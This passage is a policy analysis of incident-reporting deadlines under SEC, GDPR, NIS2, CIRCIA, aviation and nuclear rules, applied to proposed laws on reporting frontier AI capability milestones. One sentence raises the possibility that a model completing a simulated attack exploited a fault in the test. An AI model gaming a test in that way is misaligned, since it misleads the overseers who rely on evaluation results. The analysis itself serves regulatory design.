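- putting off a board committee's meeting on the question beyond the time it normally takes to convene;
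- extending internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity in order to delay the decision;
- changing the criteria for reporting an incident to management for the same purpose.

A company also cannot wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to judge the incident material. It may know enough once attackers have reached its most valuable systems or copied large amounts of especially important data. For a listed AI developer, the theft of a frontier model's weights would probably be such a case.

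These limits are hard to enforce from outside, because investors cannot see when the company knew enough to decide. The SEC had proposed that each report state when the company discovered the incident, which would have let readers count the days between discovery and disclosure. One commenter argued that this could cause confusion if a company detected an incident long before learning the fact that made it material. The final rule requires companies to describe only the "material aspects" of the incident's nature, scope and timing. An AI law with a similar trigger should require developers to report the date of the first relevant test result, so that officials could at least see how long the developer took to reach its conclusion.

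#### A short first report, then amendments

More than 150 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Some argued that companies would publish tentative or inaccurate information, including "false positives", incidents that look material at first but turn out not to be. They suggested deadlines of five business days, 15 business days with a period for correcting mistakes, or 30 days. Others wanted the deadline to be counted only from when a company had contained the attack.

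The SEC kept the four-day deadline and, as in 2004, reduced what the report must include. Companies do not have to state whether an incident is over, whether they have repaired the damage or, as a separate item, whether anyone stole data. They can also omit technical details that would hinder their response. The report focuses on the incident's basic features and its likely effect on the business, which the company will usually have studied when deciding whether the incident was material. That is a good reason to think four days is enough after the company has made that decision, but it gives little support for a four-day window that starts at the first sign of trouble, before the company has begun studying the incident.

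If some of the required information is not yet available, the company says so in the report. It may not put off finding the missing information, and it must file an amendment within four business days of having it. If an incident is so serious that the company knows it is material before knowing its effects, the company should report the incident first and add the effects later.

The SEC accepted that a few reports would be false positives, but argued that waiting would cause far more mispricing of shares. It also rejected leaving incidents to quarterly and annual reports. If one company found a material incident early in a quarter and another found one at the end, both would report at about the same time, although the first had known for weeks or months longer. California's quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use have the same weakness.

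A fixed financial trigger would have given the rule a clearer starting point, but the SEC declined to use one because some serious harms, such as damage to a company's reputation, are hard to measure. Developers would raise the same objection to a rule that relied only on test scores. They could point to Mythos Preview, which outscored people on research tasks, though Anthropic believed it could not replace the company's researchers.

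### Delay for national security

A company can postpone an Item 1.05 report if the US Attorney General determines that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. The SEC itself would have to grant any delay beyond the total of 120 days.

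A company cannot decide for itself to delay disclosure. Several commenters wanted to allow delays based on a company's own assessment of the harm that publication might do, and many wanted other law enforcement agencies to be able to grant delays. The SEC kept the Attorney General as the only decision-maker so that the system would be manageable, but other agencies can ask the Attorney General to grant a delay.

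Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who criticised the rule, doubted that companies could get a delay approved fast enough. She wrote that obtaining the Attorney General's approval within four days would be "quite a feat", and that even a successful company would at first gain only 30 days. The criticism is fair, since a company that has just been attacked must persuade a senior official outside the SEC before the deadline passes.

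Such a delay is needed because Form 8-K is public. By contrast, CIRCIA, a law Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents confidentially to the federal government within 72 hours. The rule that would put this into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The SEC said that CIRCIA is meant to help the government prepare for and respond to threats, while Item 1.05 informs investors.

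A capability report is more like a CIRCIA report. If a model can find flaws in every major web browser, officials and software companies need to know quickly, but announcing this publicly right away could encourage attackers to look for the same flaws. A confidential report would not need a national-security delay. If a law also required publication, as Ball and Kokotajlo originally proposed, it could include a procedure like the SEC's to delay the announcement without delaying the report to the government.

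### Companies that reported before they were sure

Many companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 before deciding whether they were material, although the obvious fear had been that companies would take too long to decide. Kajunski, Bruno and colleagues describe an "initial flurry" of voluntary reports under the new item in *SEC Issues New Statement on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*. According to Privacy + Security Academy's *Cybersecurity Preparedness in Light of the SEC Cybersecurity Rules* (2024), many companies gave their view of an incident's materiality in later filings. They may have reported early to avoid a later argument about whether they had delayed.

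In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024) recommended that they report other incidents under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which is for "other events". He warned that if every incident appeared under Item 1.05, investors might mistake minor incidents for serious ones and serious ones for minor ones. His statement had no legal force, but Privacy + Security Academy found that companies then used mainly Item 8.01.

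Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline. A company that uses it must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material and, if it is, file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. In effect, companies can now give an early warning under Item 8.01 and a confirmed report under Item 1.05.

This experience is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that companies will sometimes report uncertain findings early if doing so does not commit them to a conclusion. But customers and journalists often learn of a cyberattack anyway, which gives the company a reason to speak first. Outsiders may not know what an unreleased AI model can do, so its developer would feel less pressure to volunteer the information. An AI rule would therefore probably have to make the early warning compulsory, and it should keep unconfirmed findings visibly separate from confirmed ones.

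In 2026 the SEC began a wider review of what companies must disclose. In January its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on Regulation S-K, the main set of rules on non-financial disclosure. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the staff especially wanted proposals for cutting immaterial disclosures. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106, which covers companies' regular descriptions of how they manage cyber risk. Individual attacks fall under a separate rule, Item 1.05.

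In May the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026) describes. If the SEC adopts this, Form 8-K will matter more, because news that doesn't require an 8-K could stay out of official filings for twice as long.

### Applying the rule to capability milestones

Four business days would be a reasonable deadline for AI events with a clear date. These could include the first time a model passes a named test, the start of its internal use, or a formal decision that the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework. Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview on Tuesday 24 February 2026. If the start of internal use had been a listed event, a short report would have been due on Monday 2 March, five weeks before the public announcement, and could have covered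 only what Anthropic knew by then.

A list of this kind will also go out of date, and its tests may not detect a new danger. The law would therefore need a broader item for serious, unanticipated capabilities, which would rely on the developer's judgement, just as Item 1.05 relies on the company's.

The SEC's protection against stalling would be weaker if applied to AI developers. The SEC treats a company that follows its normal procedures as acting in good faith, which works because large companies have settled procedures for handling cyberattacks. AI developers change their methods much more often. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its safety policy in the same month that it began using Mythos Preview internally. A regulator would struggle to tell an honest improvement in testing from a change made to postpone a finding. A fixed limit on the time between the first credible result and the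 developer's decision would be easier to enforce than a ban on "unreasonable delay".

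## How has the 72-hour rule for data breaches worked?

Since May 2018, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required organisations in the European Union to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours. It applies to hospitals, shops and town councils as well as technology companies. The 72 hours start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, whereas the SEC's four business days start only once a company has judged a cyberattack to be material. Organisations under the GDPR therefore often have to report while they are still working out how serious a breach is. An AI developer would be in the same position if its reporting window opened at the first convincing test result.

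### What Article 33 requires

Data breaches range from the theft of a customer database to a letter posted to the wrong patient. *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* requires the organisation responsible for the data, called the controller, to notify its national regulator of a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible" within 72 hours. A controller that takes longer must explain why. Controllers do not have to report breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

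The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences, the controller's response and, where possible, roughly how many people and records it affects. If the controller doesn't yet know all this, it can send the information in phases. If the breach poses a high risk to people, the controller must also tell them directly, but the law sets no deadline in hours for doing so.

Controllers must also keep a record of every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

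### What counts as being aware

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets the word "aware" in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, it may briefly investigate whether a breach has happened, and the 72 hours do not run during that investigation.

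In one of the guidelines' examples, a customer tells a company that someone impersonating the company has sent them an email containing details of their real dealings with it. At this point the company only suspects a breach. The 72 hours start once it has investigated and found an intrusion into its network and evidence of access to personal data.

The guidelines call for the investigation to begin as soon as possible but do not limit its length. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares called the word "aware" "a bit vague" and asked how long a "short" period was. He also asked whether a company needed to document when it became aware or could just state the date in its report.

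The EDPB is stricter about what the investigation may cover. A company can use it to establish that a breach occurred, but must not hold back its report until it has fully assessed the damage. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably can't delay reporting this way.

### The Twitter decision

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to decide when Twitter became aware of a data breach caused by a bug in its Android app. When some users changed their account's email address, the bug made their protected tweets public without their knowledge. It affected at least 88,726 people in Europe between September 2017 and January 2019.

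An outside researcher reported the bug on 26 December 2018 through Twitter's scheme for rewarding people who find flaws. A contractor screened the report and passed it to Twitter's US company on 29 December. Security staff there reviewed it on 2 January, after the holidays, and the next day the company's lawyers decided to treat it as an incident. Staff opened an incident ticket on 4 January but failed to add the data protection officer to it. As a result, Twitter's Dublin company, the controller for European users, heard of the bug only on 7 January. It notified the commission the next day.

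Twitter argued that it had reported within a day or so of becoming aware of the breach, because the Dublin company had known nothing before 7 January. The commission rejected this because the US company was handling data on the Dublin company's behalf, so the Dublin company had to make sure it would hear about breaches promptly. The commission found that the Dublin company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest. Twitter's reading would have given a company with poor internal communications longer to report than a well-run one.

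| Possible start of the 72 hours | Deadline | Report of 8 January |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December, when the researcher reported the bug | 29 December | 10 days late |
| 3 January, when the US lawyers treated it as an incident (the commission's view) | 6 January | 2 days late |
| 7 January, when the Dublin company heard of it (Twitter's view) | 10 January | On time |

In December 2020, after a process that took almost two years, the commission fined Twitter €450,000. Twitter's report had been about two days late. The commission also found that Twitter's records of the breach were not good enough to show whether it had met the deadline, which partly answers Tavares's question about documents. The commission had originally proposed a fine of $150,000 to $300,000, but other regulators objected and the EDPB told it to reconsider.

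A frontier developer could easily have the same problem. An outside evaluator or a team in another country might see a dangerous ability days before the staff responsible for reporting hear of it. Under the commission's reasoning, the reporting period would start when those staff should have known, so the developer would need a way for testers to alert them quickly.

#### Other fines

The Netherlands' regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The company learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data but did not report this until 7 February. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €8 million for a notification that omitted information it could and should have included. The fine was part of a €251 million penalty for a Facebook breach in 2018. A company that reports in phases, as the rule allows, must therefore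 still include what it already knows.

These three fines total about €9 million. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) puts all GDPR fines up to 10 January 2026 at €7.1 billion. Regulators have punished companies far more heavily for how they handle and protect data than for reporting a breach late, so a large company has had little financial reason to worry about reporting a few days late.

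### Too many reports, or too few?

The law firm DLA Piper collects data breach notification figures from regulators across Europe each year. Its *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) found an average of 363 notifications a day, up from 335 the year before. The next survey found a 22% rise to 443 a day, according to the firm's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). At these rates, regulators received about 122,000 notifications in the first year, 132,000 in the second and 162,000 in the third.

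Some organisations report breaches that they don't have to. In September 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforced the same rule, was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. After talking to its staff, roughly a third of callers decided that they didn't have to report anything. James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner, said that some organisations were over-reporting to protect themselves or because they thought they had to report everything.

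The office received about 14,000 written reports in the rule's first year, compared with about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 of them, and over 82% of those needed no action from the organisation. That figure overstates how many reports were unnecessary, because an organisation may have fixed a serious breach before reporting it. Still, the office had to read thousands of reports to find those that needed its attention.

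DLA Piper suspected the opposite problem in 2025. It suggested that notifications had grown slowly because organisations were becoming warier of reporting, since a notification can lead to an investigation, a fine and claims for compensation. The 22% jump a year later makes that explanation less convincing, though a rise in attacks could have hidden continued under-reporting. Both problems can exist at once. An anxious clinic may report every misdirected letter while a company fails to report a serious breach, and nobody can tell from the totals how many breaches went unreported.

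Minor breaches take up much of regulators' time. The Irish commission received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, or about 30 per working day, and around half of them concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

AI regulators would probably receive far fewer reports than data regulators do, because there are so few frontier developers. If ten developers each sent one report a week, they would send 520 a year, slightly more than Europe's data regulators receive in a day. A shortage of experts would be a bigger problem, since a single report about a model's knowledge of biological weapons could take specialists longer to assess than hundreds of reports about misdirected letters. A developer that reported every ambiguous test result to protect itself could use up those specialists' time.

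### The plan to allow 96 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The deadline would rise from 72 to 96 hours, and organisations would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says the aim is to focus on higher-risk incidents and make compliance easier. The Commission also proposed a common form and a single EU portal for reporting incidents under several laws, because one cyberattack can require separate reports to different authorities.

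The regulators who would receive fewer reports support both changes. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* says that the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, expect the changes to reduce organisations' paperwork considerably without weakening people's protection. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* adds that the extra day would help organisations gather facts and decide whether they have to report.

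The longer deadline may not change much. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed it but expected it to make "very little difference" to most companies, because their first reports would still only outline the breach. Detailed information takes much longer than four days to collect. An extra day matters less when a report can be incomplete, and this would also apply to an AI reporting deadline.

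The higher threshold would have a larger effect and is more open to objection. At present, a regulator can notice that a company has underestimated a breach, because the company must report even moderate risks. Under the proposal, a company that wrongly judged the risk to be less than high would not report the breach, and the regulator would learn of the mistake only by inspecting the company's records or hearing from someone else. Regulators could also miss a series of small breaches with a common cause.

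The higher threshold could also make it unclear when the 96 hours start. A company can often confirm quickly that someone has copied its files, but it may need days to judge whether the risk to people is high. It might then argue that the 96 hours start only after that judgement, which would bring the European rule closer to the SEC's.

The 72-hour rule remains in force. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position kept both the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold. But governments rejected the single EU portal. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want one entry point in each country instead. Some governments had called the Commission's approach an inadequate answer to Europe's inconsistent reporting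 rules, in comments gathered in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though the German objections described in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl 2026) were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

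### Two rules for critical services

The EU and the United States have each adopted a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents at companies that provide essential services such as energy, transport and health care. The EU set its deadline in a directive called NIS2, and the United States set its own in CIRCIA, the confidential reporting law that the SEC contrasted with its own public disclosure rule.

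| | GDPR, Article 33 | NIS2 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the time | Awareness of a personal data breach | Awareness of a significant incident | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident has occurred |
| Early warning | None | 24 hours | None, but 24 hours to report a ransom payment |
| Main notification | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Later reports | In phases, without undue further delay | Final report one month after the main notification | Updates when substantial new information emerges |
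| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, though many countries adopted it late | Final rule awaiting approval |

In the first 24 hours, NIS2 requires a company only to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. By 72 hours, the company must add an initial assessment of the incident's severity and impact. The final report covers the probable root cause and the company's response. If the incident is still going on after a month, the company sends a progress report, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

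Two other features of NIS2 are relevant to AI. An incident can be significant because it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so. The authority must also respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the company asks for it. A developer might be more willing to share an uncertain finding about a model if it could expect expert help the next day.

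There is little evidence yet about how well these stages work. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

#### CIRCIA's long delay

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 after major attacks, including those on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, showed how much the government depended on companies volunteering information (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which in April 2024 proposed a rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations and, by the agency's estimate, produce more than 200,000 reports by 2033.

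CISA's proposal addresses the same problem as the EDPB's guidelines and is more specific. A company may need some preliminary analysis before it can reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but CISA expects this to take "hours, not days".

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Many of the comments it received asked for a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other federal requirements, Mascellino reports. The agency sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting it with existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

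More than four years after Congress chose a 72-hour deadline, it still does not apply to any private company. The AI Incident Reporting Act could be delayed in the same way, because its seven-day deadline would apply only after the Commerce Department had set thresholds and designated models. Congress could avoid this by writing an initial threshold into the law, such as an amount of training compute, and letting the department revise it later.

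### Is a capability finding like a data breach?

Breaches should be reported quickly partly so that victims can protect themselves. People whose card details have leaked can cancel their cards, and a company whose supplier has been hacked can disconnect from it. A capability milestone has no victims yet, and whether anyone can act on a report depends on the capability. When Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, the makers of that software could write fixes, so each day of warning was useful. If a model became able to replace a company's AI researchers, the public could do little within 72 hours. A government might use the time to inspect the company's safeguards or security, but only if it had the staff and legal powers.

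Breaches and capability findings also involve different evidence. A breach has already happened, and investigators can usually examine access logs, copied files or a ransom note. They may not find everything, but more work tends to bring them closer to an answer. A capability finding is partly a prediction about what a model would do elsewhere, with better tools or against better defences. Testers have an advantage over breach investigators because they can run the model again, but repeating a test can't settle whether a model that broke into a simulated network could also break into a well-defended real one.

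The EDPB's standard would therefore suit some milestones much better than others. If a model completes a simulated attack, its testers can check within days whether it exploited a fault in the test or found the answers online. They can then be reasonably certain about what it did, even if they disagree about how dangerous this is. Seventy-two hours would then be enough for a short report.

The standard would work poorly for the automation of AI research, where early claims can prove overstated on follow-up, as they did with Mythos Preview. A company facing a 72-hour deadline might report every such claim, as cautious organisations do with minor data breaches. Or it might say for months that it was not yet reasonably certain, and the regulator would have no logs to disprove this.

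A rule like the GDPR's requirement to record unreported breaches would help with this second danger. A developer that decided a finding fell short of a milestone would have to record the date, the test, the result and its reasons. If it announced the same capability three months later, the regulator could look up when its staff first saw signs of it.

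## How do aviation and nuclear rules separate the first notice from the investigation?

When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its operator must tell the regulator within hours, but has 60 days to send a written account of what happened. Aviation rules also require a quick notice first and allow more time for the explanation. In both industries the regulator usually knows when to expect the fuller account. The GDPR also lets organisations report in phases, but it sets no date for the later ones.

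### Europe's aviation rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers "occurrences". These are safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected. A crack that a mechanic finds in a hangar can therefore count, even if it has never affected a flight. The regulation is meant to supply the information that the whole industry needs to manage safety, according to *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

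Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, ground crew and people who design or build aircraft must report within 72 hours any occurrence that may pose a significant risk. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to tell the national authority or EASA. If its analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, the employer must send any preliminary results and planned fixes within 30 days of the individual's report. The final results are due, "in principle", within three months of that report.

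Suppose a mechanic finds a crack at noon on Monday 1 June 2026 and everyone uses all the time available.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The mechanic reports the crack to the airline | Thursday 4 June |
| The airline reports it to the authority | Sunday 7 June |
| The airline sends its preliminary analysis and planned fixes | 4 July |
| The airline sends its final analysis | 4 September |

The authority may wait six days for the first report, but it can request the analysis if nobody sends it. The first report can also be incomplete. The regulation lists basic details to record, such as the date, place and type of event, but allows the entry "unknown" until someone supplies the information.

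Companies must classify the risk of each occurrence, but the authority reviews the classification, can have it amended and must endorse it. Under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, by contrast, a company that wrongly considers an attack immaterial may never report it.

A deadline for individual employees would help prevent what happened at Twitter, where staff in one part of the company knew about a bug days before the people responsible for reporting it did. A tester who saw a model do something dangerous would have to record it in an internal system within 72 hours. The company would then find it hard to argue that it had not known.

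### Protection for people who report

People are less likely to report a mistake if they expect to lose their job or their licence for it. The regulation therefore requires a "just culture", in which front-line staff do not face punishment for actions and decisions that fit their experience and training. It protects both the person who reports and anyone the report mentions:

- employers may not penalise them because of the information supplied;
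- authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings;
- governments must not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learned about only through the report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise;
- national databases may not contain their names or addresses.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. People who must report but deliberately don't are also meant to lose protection if a colleague's report mentions them. Outsiders can still sue, since the regulation leaves civil claims to national law.

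The best-known evidence that protecting people from punishment increases reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 a new law let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports at Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

A sixtyfold increase is very unlikely to be chance, but protection may not explain all of it, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence. The figures cover one organisation before and after the change, with no comparison group that kept the old rules. They also do not measure how many of the new reports were important or whether flying became safer. The evidence supports combining a duty to report with protection, but it is not enough to tell how much protection would achieve alone.

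An AI rule would need to protect individuals as well as companies. H.R. 9477 would limit how governments and courts could use a report against a developer, but an employee may be more worried about retaliation by the developer. Removing names from reports would help less than it does in aviation. An airline may have thousands of pilots, whereas five people might have run the test that revealed a new ability, and their managers would know who they were. A ban on retaliation would therefore matter more than anonymity.

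### America's rules for accidents and defects

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident and certain serious incidents. *For the record fix it*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), counts 12 such incidents. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but has to file one for these incidents only if the NTSB asks.

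The NTSB then runs its own investigation, which often takes a year or more. The operator can report quickly partly because it does not have to find the cause first. No government body has a comparable role for AI, so a developer would investigate its own finding.

An aircraft manufacturer is more like an AI developer than an airline is, because it learns about its product from tests and engineering reviews as well as from accidents. Under 14 CFR 21.3, the manufacturer must report certain defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours after it "has determined" that they have occurred (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A report due on a weekend can wait until Monday.

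Under the FAA's 24-hour limit, the manufacturer does more work before its time starts than under the European rule, so the limit is less strict than it looks. According to the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, the company first collects information and investigates the event, then decides whether it has to report, and then reports. An important part of the investigation therefore comes before the first notice and is not subject to the 24-hour limit.

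The duty also does not cover every serious defect, according to a training sheet from ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair companies. The defect must have led to an event on a fixed list, such as the complete loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic power system during a flight. Leaking flammable fluid counts only in certain places, such as near a likely source of ignition. A separate paragraph of the rule extends the duty to defects in delivered products that the manufacturer determines could cause a listed event.

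#### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack. Pilots were supposed to see an alert when the sensors disagreed. Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers discovered in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional display.

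Boeing reviewed the problem, concluded that it did not affect safety and decided to fix it in a later software update. Leaders of the House of Representatives' transport committee disclosed that Boeing had planned the update for 2020. The company told the FAA about the fault in November 2018, more than a year after discovering it. Lion Air Flight 610 had already crashed on 29 October, killing 189 people.

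The plane crashed after a faulty sensor reading led its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, because it could have helped maintenance staff find the bad sensor after an earlier flight.

The 24-hour rule probably never applied. Before the crash, the fault had not led to any event on the FAA's list, and Boeing had not determined that it could, because it had concluded that the fault did not endanger the aircraft. The NTSB's rules did not apply either, because nothing had yet happened that an operator had to report. Boeing had a separate duty to build planes that matched the approved design, which included a working alert, but that duty set no 24-hour deadline for reporting a mismatch.

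A shorter deadline would have made no difference. The rule left Boeing to judge whether the fault was dangerous, and Boeing decided it was not, so the 24-hour period never started. An AI developer could similarly decide that a model capable of writing advanced cyberattacks is not dangerous, if the developer believed its safeguards would prevent misuse. To avoid this, a law could require developers to report the ability itself and give their view of the risk separately, so that the regulator could disagree.

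### Nuclear power: hours, then 60 days

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, introduced its rule on immediate notices in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators had one hour to report any of 12 types of event. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* describes how the agency amended the rule in 1983, 1992 and 2000, dropping some types of event and moving others to deadlines of four or eight hours.

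The SEC settled on four business days as a compromise, but the NRC based its deadlines on when it would need the information. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC set out to reduce reports of events with little safety significance while still hearing promptly about events that might require it to act or to answer public concern.

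Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as of July 2026, an operator that declares an emergency must first tell state or local agencies. It must then call the NRC immediately, and no later than an hour after the declaration. The table gives example deadlines for other events. The averages come from NRC figures for 2000 to 2022 and include notices that operators later retracted.

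| Deadline | Event | Average notices per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Staff depart from the plant's operating limits, as the rules allow in an emergency | 0.005 |
| 4 hours | Staff begin a shutdown that the operating limits require | 0.171 |
| 4 hours | The system that shuts down the reactor activates while it is running | 0.466 |
| 4 hours | The operator plans a news release, or a notice to another agency, about health, safety or the environment | 0.527 |
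| 8 hours | The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded | 0.138 |
| 8 hours | The plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly reduces safety | 0.262 |
| 8 hours | The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate with outsiders | 0.778 |

Such short deadlines are possible because most of these events happen at a definite time. Staff know when the shutdown system activated, for example. The initial call must identify the emergency class or the part of the rule that applies, but staff can make it before they can explain the cause.

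While the event continues, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of new assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a communication line to the NRC open if asked. A similar duty to report unexplained behaviour would suit AI, since testers often see a model do something before they can explain it.

For many of the same events, a second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. The report can take much more work than the quick notice. The NRC estimates that the notice takes about four hours of staff time when a radioactively contaminated person has to go to hospital. A 60-day report on the same event, which the NRC considered requiring instead, would take about 80 hours.

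In the nuclear industry, the quick notice mainly helps the regulator respond, while the written report helps other companies avoid the same failure. In comments to the NRC on a petition to end non-emergency notices, several companies named the written reports among their main sources of lessons from other plants. They did not expect losing the quick notices to hurt them.

### Taking back a notice

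An operator that reports within eight hours will sometimes be wrong. The NRC lets it retract a notice, with an explanation, if further analysis shows the event did not have to be reported.

On 19 April 2018, staff at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee notified the NRC that the plant's limits on gas in some emergency cooling pipes might not be strict enough. They based the notice on a preliminary analysis, and while they did further work, they checked the pipes more often and used stricter limits. They retracted the notice on 5 June, 47 days later (NRC, 2018). A full written report would have been due within 60 days, so the plant had time to check its finding before writing one.

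An operator may retract a notice even though something did go wrong. In October 2009 the operator of Three Mile Island reported that three safety relief valves had not opened at their set points. It sent the notice less than five hours after the event and had retracted it by 11 December. The campaign group TMIA points out in *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event* that the valves had still malfunctioned. The retraction meant only that the problem no longer counted as a reportable event. Similarly, an AI developer might confirm a model's test result but decide that it fell below the legal threshold. The record should distinguish this from a retraction made because the test was faulty.

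The NRC's regulatory analysis doesn't give the percentage of notices that operators retract, but it reports that retraction rates had fallen in recent years for every type of event the agency was considering dropping. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024) says the agency also examined data on submitted and retracted notices before it clarified its guidance on degraded and unanalysed conditions. This suggests that clearer definitions are one way to reduce mistaken notices without giving operators longer to report.

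The NRC considered longer deadlines, which would have given operators time to recognize that some events were not reportable, instead of sending a notice and retracting it later. The agency concluded that this would save only a marginal amount of work. That is good evidence that correcting an early notice can take little work, though the NRC was counting staff time and did not estimate the harm from public alarm.

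Notices to the NRC could alarm the public, because the agency normally posts them on its website by the next business day. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by keeping provisional notices confidential at first.

#### Dropping notices that nobody needs

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish all its non-emergency notices. In June 2024 the agency's staff proposed a smaller cut, which Furstenau (2024) explained to the commissioners in *Proposed Rule*. It would drop six of the reporting requirements, which covered events that were not important to safety, did not need prompt action or would come to light in other ways. By the NRC's averages, these six produced about 70% of the notices. Dropping them would have saved about $3.7 million over the remaining life of the country's reactors, with future savings discounted at 7% a year.

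One staff member objected that the change would reduce openness and shift work to the inspectors the NRC stations at each plant. Another suggested keeping several of the requirements but allowing more than eight hours for them. All six requirements were still in the rule in July 2026. In September, the NRC proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

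The $3.7 million is small for a whole industry over several decades. Notices are short and rare, at about 2.3 a year per reactor in recent figures. If a mature industry with more than 90 reactors can manage this, the paperwork for a few AI milestones a year should not be a serious objection to reporting them.

### What carries over to AI

A deadline of hours would usually be too short for AI. The NRC staffs an operations centre to take calls at any time, has inspectors at the plants and can send more people. A government office that received a notice about an AI model at 3 a.m. might have nobody able to understand it until the next working day, or later if it first had to find an expert in biological weapons. Such a deadline makes sense only for dangers that someone is ready to act on at once, such as a model attacking computers outside the company.

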